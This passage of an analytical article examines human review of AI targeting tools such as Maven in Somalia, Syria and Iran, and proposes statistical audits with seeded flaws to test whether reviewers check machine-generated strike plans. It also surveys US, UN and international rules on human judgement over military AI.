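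The people who received the report, by contrast, saw a familiar military format, which CNN's account suggests made the analysis look like conventional intelligence. Readers who don't know that a machine produced a conclusion can't be deferring to the machine, so these readers were trusting an analyst. The second use of AI had removed the signs that might have made them suspicious. A line such as "Cargo identified by chatbot, manifest not rechecked" would have shown them what to check.

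Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Better source labels would help with both human and AI assessments, since a careless analyst can also leave out the basis for a claim.

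The officials who stopped the boarding carried out a substantive review, which they had time for because intercepting a ship takes a while. A missile would have left them much less time. The case also became public only because somebody caught the error. False reports that nobody questions don't produce such news stories, so one success doesn't show how often these reviews succeed.

Two days before CNN's story, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The ship incident supports their concern about approval, because several people let the report through before anyone examined its basis. It is less clearly an example of excessive speed, since there was still time to call off the operation.

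### Maven in Somalia and Syria

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting safer on average. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, tried to answer this by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. At the time, Maven was a detection tool, not the broader system the US later used in Iran. Airwars published the study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), with The Intercept in November.

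Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five could easily have arisen by chance, because it reflects only about nine harmful strikes before and a little over 30 afterwards.

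AI might have contributed to the larger number of strikes, because Maven is meant partly to find more targets and shorten the time needed to attack them. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes shortly before. Strikes in Somalia had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. After the change, officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI.

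The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare AI-assisted strikes with unassisted ones in the same period. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is fair, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either.

The early software was unreliable in some places. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through The Intercept, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had collected thousands of hours of the drone video used for training. They also describe software from nearly a decade ago.

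Shabibi's account of a 2019 raid in Syria shows that a correct detection can also end badly. US special forces were attacking the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

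The software appears to have correctly detected a vehicle. A box around a car doesn't identify the people inside or their intentions, so if Barakat's account is correct, a person mistakenly judged them a threat. That makes the case a poor example of following wrong machine advice. The detection may still have influenced the decision, because a newly highlighted vehicle beside a raid looks more suspicious than one among many cars on a road. To judge the commander's decision, an investigator would need to see the video and know how many seconds the commander had to study it.

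### The military's case for AI

The armed forces and their suppliers argue that people remain in charge and that AI helps them decide. The Barisha detection gives this argument some support, since the software detected a vehicle that trained observers had overlooked. In another raid, such a vehicle could have been carrying armed reinforcements. A Palantir spokesperson, responding to Airwars and The Intercept, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

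Speed could also help commanders, if they use faster information to stop strikes as well as to start them. Kahn and colleagues report that Central Command used Maven in Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, work that had once taken hours or days. A commander who learns at 12:05 that children have arrived at a target can cancel a 12:30 strike, but a warning at 15:00 comes too late.

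Most of the published record is about the number of targets and strikes. According to O'Connor, 13,000 targets had been struck in Iran by the end of the first month, or more than 400 a day. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure long-term funding. These counts don't show how many of the targets were correct, or how many bad ones the reviewers removed.

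Because Maven supported nearly every strike, there are also almost no strikes without it to use as a comparison. Analysts could compare the war with an earlier air campaign, but the enemy, the rules and the weapons would differ too. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that it displayed the target on a map.

Even if AI has made each strike less likely to be a mistake, a campaign with many more strikes can still hit more wrong targets in total. A commander might defend the larger campaign if it shortened the war, but that defense would be about strategy, not targeting accuracy.

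Minab is the military's strongest argument for more automation, because people maintained the database and left a wrong entry in it. Software could compare 1,000 target records with public maps far faster than any staff. If it flagged 50 of them, one analyst spending ten minutes on each would finish in a little over eight hours, whereas examining all 1,000 would take 167 hours. The comparison should catch an error like targeting a school that appears on a public map. It would miss buildings that the maps label wrongly or not at all, so analysts would also need to check some unflagged targets.

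When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about its databases, the agency pointed to the thorough work of the analysts assigned to them, according to The Decoder. It did not directly address the flaws or the delay in replacing its older database.

Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems in Iran had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That account largely clears the software but reflects badly on how commanders used it. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If the reviewers could not keep up with the targets, commanders could have slowed the strikes or added reviewers. Choosing to do neither would be a human decision about pace, which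 reviewers could not correct by being more sceptical of the machine.

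## How to test whether review is substantive

Public reports don't show how carefully reviewers in Gaza or Iran checked the targets they approved. A headquarters can find this out about its own reviewers, but it learns very little from their approval rate, which is the easiest figure to collect.

### What the approval rate hides

The approval rate combines the sound plans and the flawed plans that a reviewer lets through:

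approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·m

Suppose 5% of plans are flawed and reviewers reject 2% of sound ones. A reviewer who catches none of the flawed plans would approve 98.1% of all plans, and one who catches four in five would approve 94.1%, a difference of only four percentage points.

If two reviewers reject sound plans equally often, their approval rates can't differ by more than the share of plans that are flawed, so the difference shrinks as the software improves. For example, if both reject 2% of sound plans, but one catches 80% of flawed plans and the other catches none, they approve 94.1% and 98.1% of all plans when 5% are flawed. When only 1% are flawed, they approve 97.2% and 98.0%. A reviewer who catches no flaws can also reach 94.1% in the 5% case by rejecting about 6% of sound plans over trivial matters such as formatting.

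An auditor who knew the share of plans that are flawed (e) and the false rejection rate (f) could solve the formula for the miss rate (m), but small errors in e or f would make the result unreliable. If 5% of plans are flawed, an error of one percentage point in the false rejection rate changes the calculated miss rate by 19 points.

A long run of approvals is more informative. If 5% of plans are flawed, the more careful of the two reviewers would approve 100 in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But such a run is unremarkable if flaws are very rare or if analysts have already removed the bad plans.

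### Five better measures

Time per decision is most useful for identifying approvals that were too fast to include a real check. Nobody can open a target record, find a new image and compare the two in four seconds, so four-second approvals can't have included that check. A four-minute approval proves much less, because the reviewer may have spent the time answering messages. Comparing times within a plan also helps. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every pairing, whether its record is two days old or five months old, probably isn't adjusting the check to the risk.

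Counting how often reviewers open the evidence comes closer to measuring the check itself. But people can open evidence without taking it in, as some students in the life-support experiments did. The count also depends on the screen's layout. If a designer moves the latest image onto the approval page, reviewers will open fewer files even if they look at the image more carefully than before.

A count of changes shows that reviewers sometimes alter the plan, but most changes may have nothing to do with whether the target is right. An auditor should count removed targets separately from changes such as a new take-off time, and then check whether the removals were justified. If superiors expect a certain number of changes, reviewers can easily reach it by swapping one suitable aircraft for another.

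Written reasons are useful when they contain something that could be false. A reviewer could write "Valid military target" for every pairing in the plan, but "No vehicles at the dock in the image of 3 May" fits only one, and the auditor can check it against the image. Reviewers can also copy the software's rationale or have a language model write a new one, so a well-written reason is not evidence of a careful check.

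The fifth measure is agreement with a second reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's answer. The raw percentage is misleading because most pairings are sound. Suppose 20 of 400 pairings are flawed, and the second reviewer catches 16 of those but wrongly rejects 38 sound ones. An official reviewer who approves everything unread would still agree with the second reviewer on 346 of the 400, or 86.5%.

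Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Someone who approves everything would agree with the blind reviewer 86.5% of the time, but kappa would be zero because that agreement is no higher than chance. Kappa doesn't show who was right when the two disagree. Only 16 of the blind reviewer's 54 objections were correct, so somebody has to settle each disagreement with further evidence.

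### Planting known flaws

All five measures describe what reviewers do, and none gives the miss rate. For that, the auditor needs an exercise with seeded errors.

Exercise staff can base realistic flaws on the headquarters' own past errors, such as outdated records, mislabelled buildings and the choice of weapons whose sensors don't work through cloud. The best place to plant a flaw is a copy of the target database. If the staff mark a furniture shop as an ammunition store in that copy and let the software draft the plan, it will choose a weapon and calculate civilian harm as if the shop were an ammunition store. If they change only the label on the finished plan, the weapon and the harm calculation won't match it, and the reviewer may notice an inconsistency that a real error wouldn't produce.

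Each flaw also has to be findable. Before the exercise, two experienced officers with plenty of time should try to find it using only the information the reviewers will have. If they can't, the flaw tests the intelligence they were given rather than the review. Some flaws should be targets that the plan leaves out, so that the test also measures omission errors.

Reviewers may know that exercises sometimes contain planted flaws, but they should not know how many or where. The number should vary, and some plans should have none, because reviewers who expect exactly one flaw will stop looking once they find it. The staff who planted the flaws should stay out of the room, because a glance could give one away, and they shouldn't reuse a flaw that reviewers have already discussed.

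The score has to include misses and false rejections. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the problem. A reviewer who removes pairing 17 because the aircraft seems too slow, for example, has stopped the strike by luck.

Auditors should not seed errors in live operations. A seeded error could kill people if the reviewer missed it and the next safeguard failed. Reviewers might also start to treat a suspicious pairing as a probable test and take longer to report it. Auditors should also keep false exercise records out of the real database, where they would be the kind of error the exercise was meant to prevent. To get evidence from real operations, the auditor can have a blind reviewer judge a sample of live plans, ideally early enough to act on an objection before the strikes.

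People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so an exercise probably underestimates the miss rate. Comparing review times in the exercise with those in the logs can partly check for this. If reviewers spend four minutes on a pairing in the exercise and 40 seconds in normal work, the exercise measures how well they can review when they take much longer than usual.

### How many flaws the test needs

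A reviewer who catches three flaws out of three may be good or lucky. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of catching all three. The chance of catching 13 in a row is 5.5%, and the chance of catching 14 is 4.4%. So even if a reviewer misses none, an auditor needs to test at least 14 flaws to conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least 80%.

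This test is hard on good reviewers, because a single miss means failure. A longer test can allow a few misses and give the same confidence:

| Seeded flaws | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the reviewer catches 90% | Chance of passing if the reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 81% |
| 37 | 3 | 49% | 89% |

A failed 14-flaw test therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is bad. A much shorter test can show that a reviewer is very bad. Someone who catches at least half of all flaws would miss five in a row at most about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are strong evidence of a catch rate below half. An auditor who suspects that a unit approves everything unread could confirm it in an afternoon.

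The calculation assumes that the flaws are separate tests of the same ability. If all fourteen flaws are outdated records, the test measures only how well a reviewer finds outdated records. If seven people review two flaws each, the result describes the group and could hide one person who never checks anything. Repeating the test until somebody passes also defeats its purpose. A reviewer with an 80% chance of catching each flaw has about a 36% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the headquarters should report every attempt.

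The same exercise gives the false rejection rate. If 5% of pairings are flawed, an exercise with 14 flawed pairings also has 266 sound ones. A reviewer who rejects 27 of the sound pairings has a false rejection rate of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%.

### Testing at a realistic flaw rate

Putting all 14 flaws into one 40-target plan would make 35% of the pairings wrong. Any sensible reviewer would start checking everything after finding the third. In normal work they might see one flaw in 40 pairings and check less carefully, so the test would probably underestimate the miss rate.

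If one pairing in 40 is flawed, a test with 14 flaws needs 560 pairings, which take about 47 hours to check at five minutes each. A headquarters could spread them over several months of routine training. This takes far longer than a test held in a single afternoon, but it is the only version that gives reviewers time to get used to sound plans.

It can be useful to run both the crowded test and the realistic one. If a group of reviewers catches 13 of 14 flaws in the crowded test and 6 of 14 in the realistic one, they know how to find flaws but have stopped looking for them. More lessons in reading imagery would probably do little for them, but shorter shifts, fewer pairings or evidence that is quicker to open might help more. Detecting smaller differences takes much larger tests. The headquarters would need about 80 flaws in each test to reliably detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to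 40%.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules on human judgement and military AI sets an acceptable miss rate, and an inspector could have trouble showing that a unit had broken any of them by approving every plan unread.

Directive 3000.09 may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

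The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it is unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgment. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must also verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training allow such judgment. A unit could meet all these requirements and still approve every plan, because they only concern whether people are able to use their judgment.

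The directive doesn't use the term "automation bias", but it does require the officials to confirm before fielding that somebody is monitoring changes in how people use the weapon that could contribute to failures. Its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a gradual shift toward automatic approval arguably counts as such a change. However, the directive sets no threshold for that shift, and the requirement doesn't apply to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive also doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system.

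CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. A House subcommittee has moved in the same direction with language that covers systems used for target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

A Senate committee's draft bill from June 2026 would help auditors more directly. It would require records of target selection data and logic, and a central store of data on failures and near misses, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses matter because they include flaws that reviewers caught, which otherwise leave little trace. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is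 Up For Debate* says the bill doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. The draft also relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their paper on the West Point cadets, covers planning software and the commander who approves its plans. But a unit can comply by holding a course, and no briefing in Skitka's flight-monitoring experiment came close to eliminating commission errors.

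The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went further in its provisional text of May 2025, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A unit that had never taken any such measure would fail to meet this standard, though a weak measure, such as a yearly questionnaire, might be enough to pass.

The UN text has other limits. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That generally wouldn't include planning software that waits for a commander's approval, but it might include a system that fires unless somebody vetoes the attack. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text didn't make clear that a lack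 of human control warrants a prohibition. The GGE produced a draft report in July 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to weaken the definition. The wording on automation bias may have changed since May 2025.

| Text | Does it cover planning software? | What could an inspector check? | Could a unit that approves everything fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | Training certificates, interface, tests before fielding | Not clearly, because "appropriate" has no definition |
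| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Whether reviewers had suitable training | Not if they had the training |
| UN expert group's provisional text (May 2025) | Generally not, if a person must approve each strike | Whether the unit has measures against automation bias | Yes, if it has none |

Such a unit could still break the law of war. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording used by the United States, Britain and NATO and finds that all three rest on the same legal duties, including precaution. Approving a plan without reading it is hard to reconcile with that duty. A legal inquiry usually starts with a particular strike, often after people have died, but the review can be tested before then.

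Such a unit would clearly fail a rule like "Reviewers must catch at least 80% of seeded flaws and reject no more than 15% of sound pairings". Using a single number is open to fair objections. It would make little sense for missile defence, where nobody has time to check, and a headquarters might train its reviewers only to pass the test.

The Cove proposes a grid of standards that depend on the stage of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI. With five stages, three speeds and three roles, the grid has 45 cells, and testing each cell with 14 flaws would take 630 flaws in total. A headquarters would have to start with the few kinds of review it does most often, or those in which a mistake could kill the most civilians.

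### A short audit

An outside auditor with access to the logs and a copy of the software could work in this order:

1. Compare approval times with the time needed to open the relevant evidence, and see whether reviewers spend longer on riskier pairings.
2. Pick 30 approved pairings at random, have someone judge them without seeing the software's answer, and settle any disagreements with further evidence.
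3. Check a sample of written reasons against the images and reports they cite.
4. Trace every objection from the past three months to find out whether it changed the plan, and who overruled it if it didn't.
5. Run an exercise with at least 14 seeded flaws of several kinds, including missing targets, at a rate close to the real one.
6. Report misses and false rejections together, for each kind of flaw, and compare how reviewers worked in the exercise with how they work normally.
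7. Repeat the exercise after a major software upgrade or a large change of staff.

The fourth step matters because catching a flaw does not always stop the strike. If an analyst objects to pairing 17 but a superior approves it without new evidence, the strike goes ahead even though the analyst's miss rate is low.

Some signs of nominal approval are visible before any exercise:

- Reviewers approve old and new target records equally fast.
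- The recorded reasons would fit almost any pairing.
- Reviewers change timings and aircraft but never remove a target.
- Nobody can describe the last flaw that a reviewer caught.
- Approvals continue at the same rate when the imagery system is down.

The last of these is the most damning, because reviewers who normally look at the images should slow down when they can't see them.

An auditor should also ask whether the software's results are plausible taken together. In Britain, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, for embezzlement. In a 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues describe this as automation bias, in which people found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. If targeting software reports that nearly every warehouse in a town is an ammunition store,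 somebody should question the total, even if each record looks convincing by itself.
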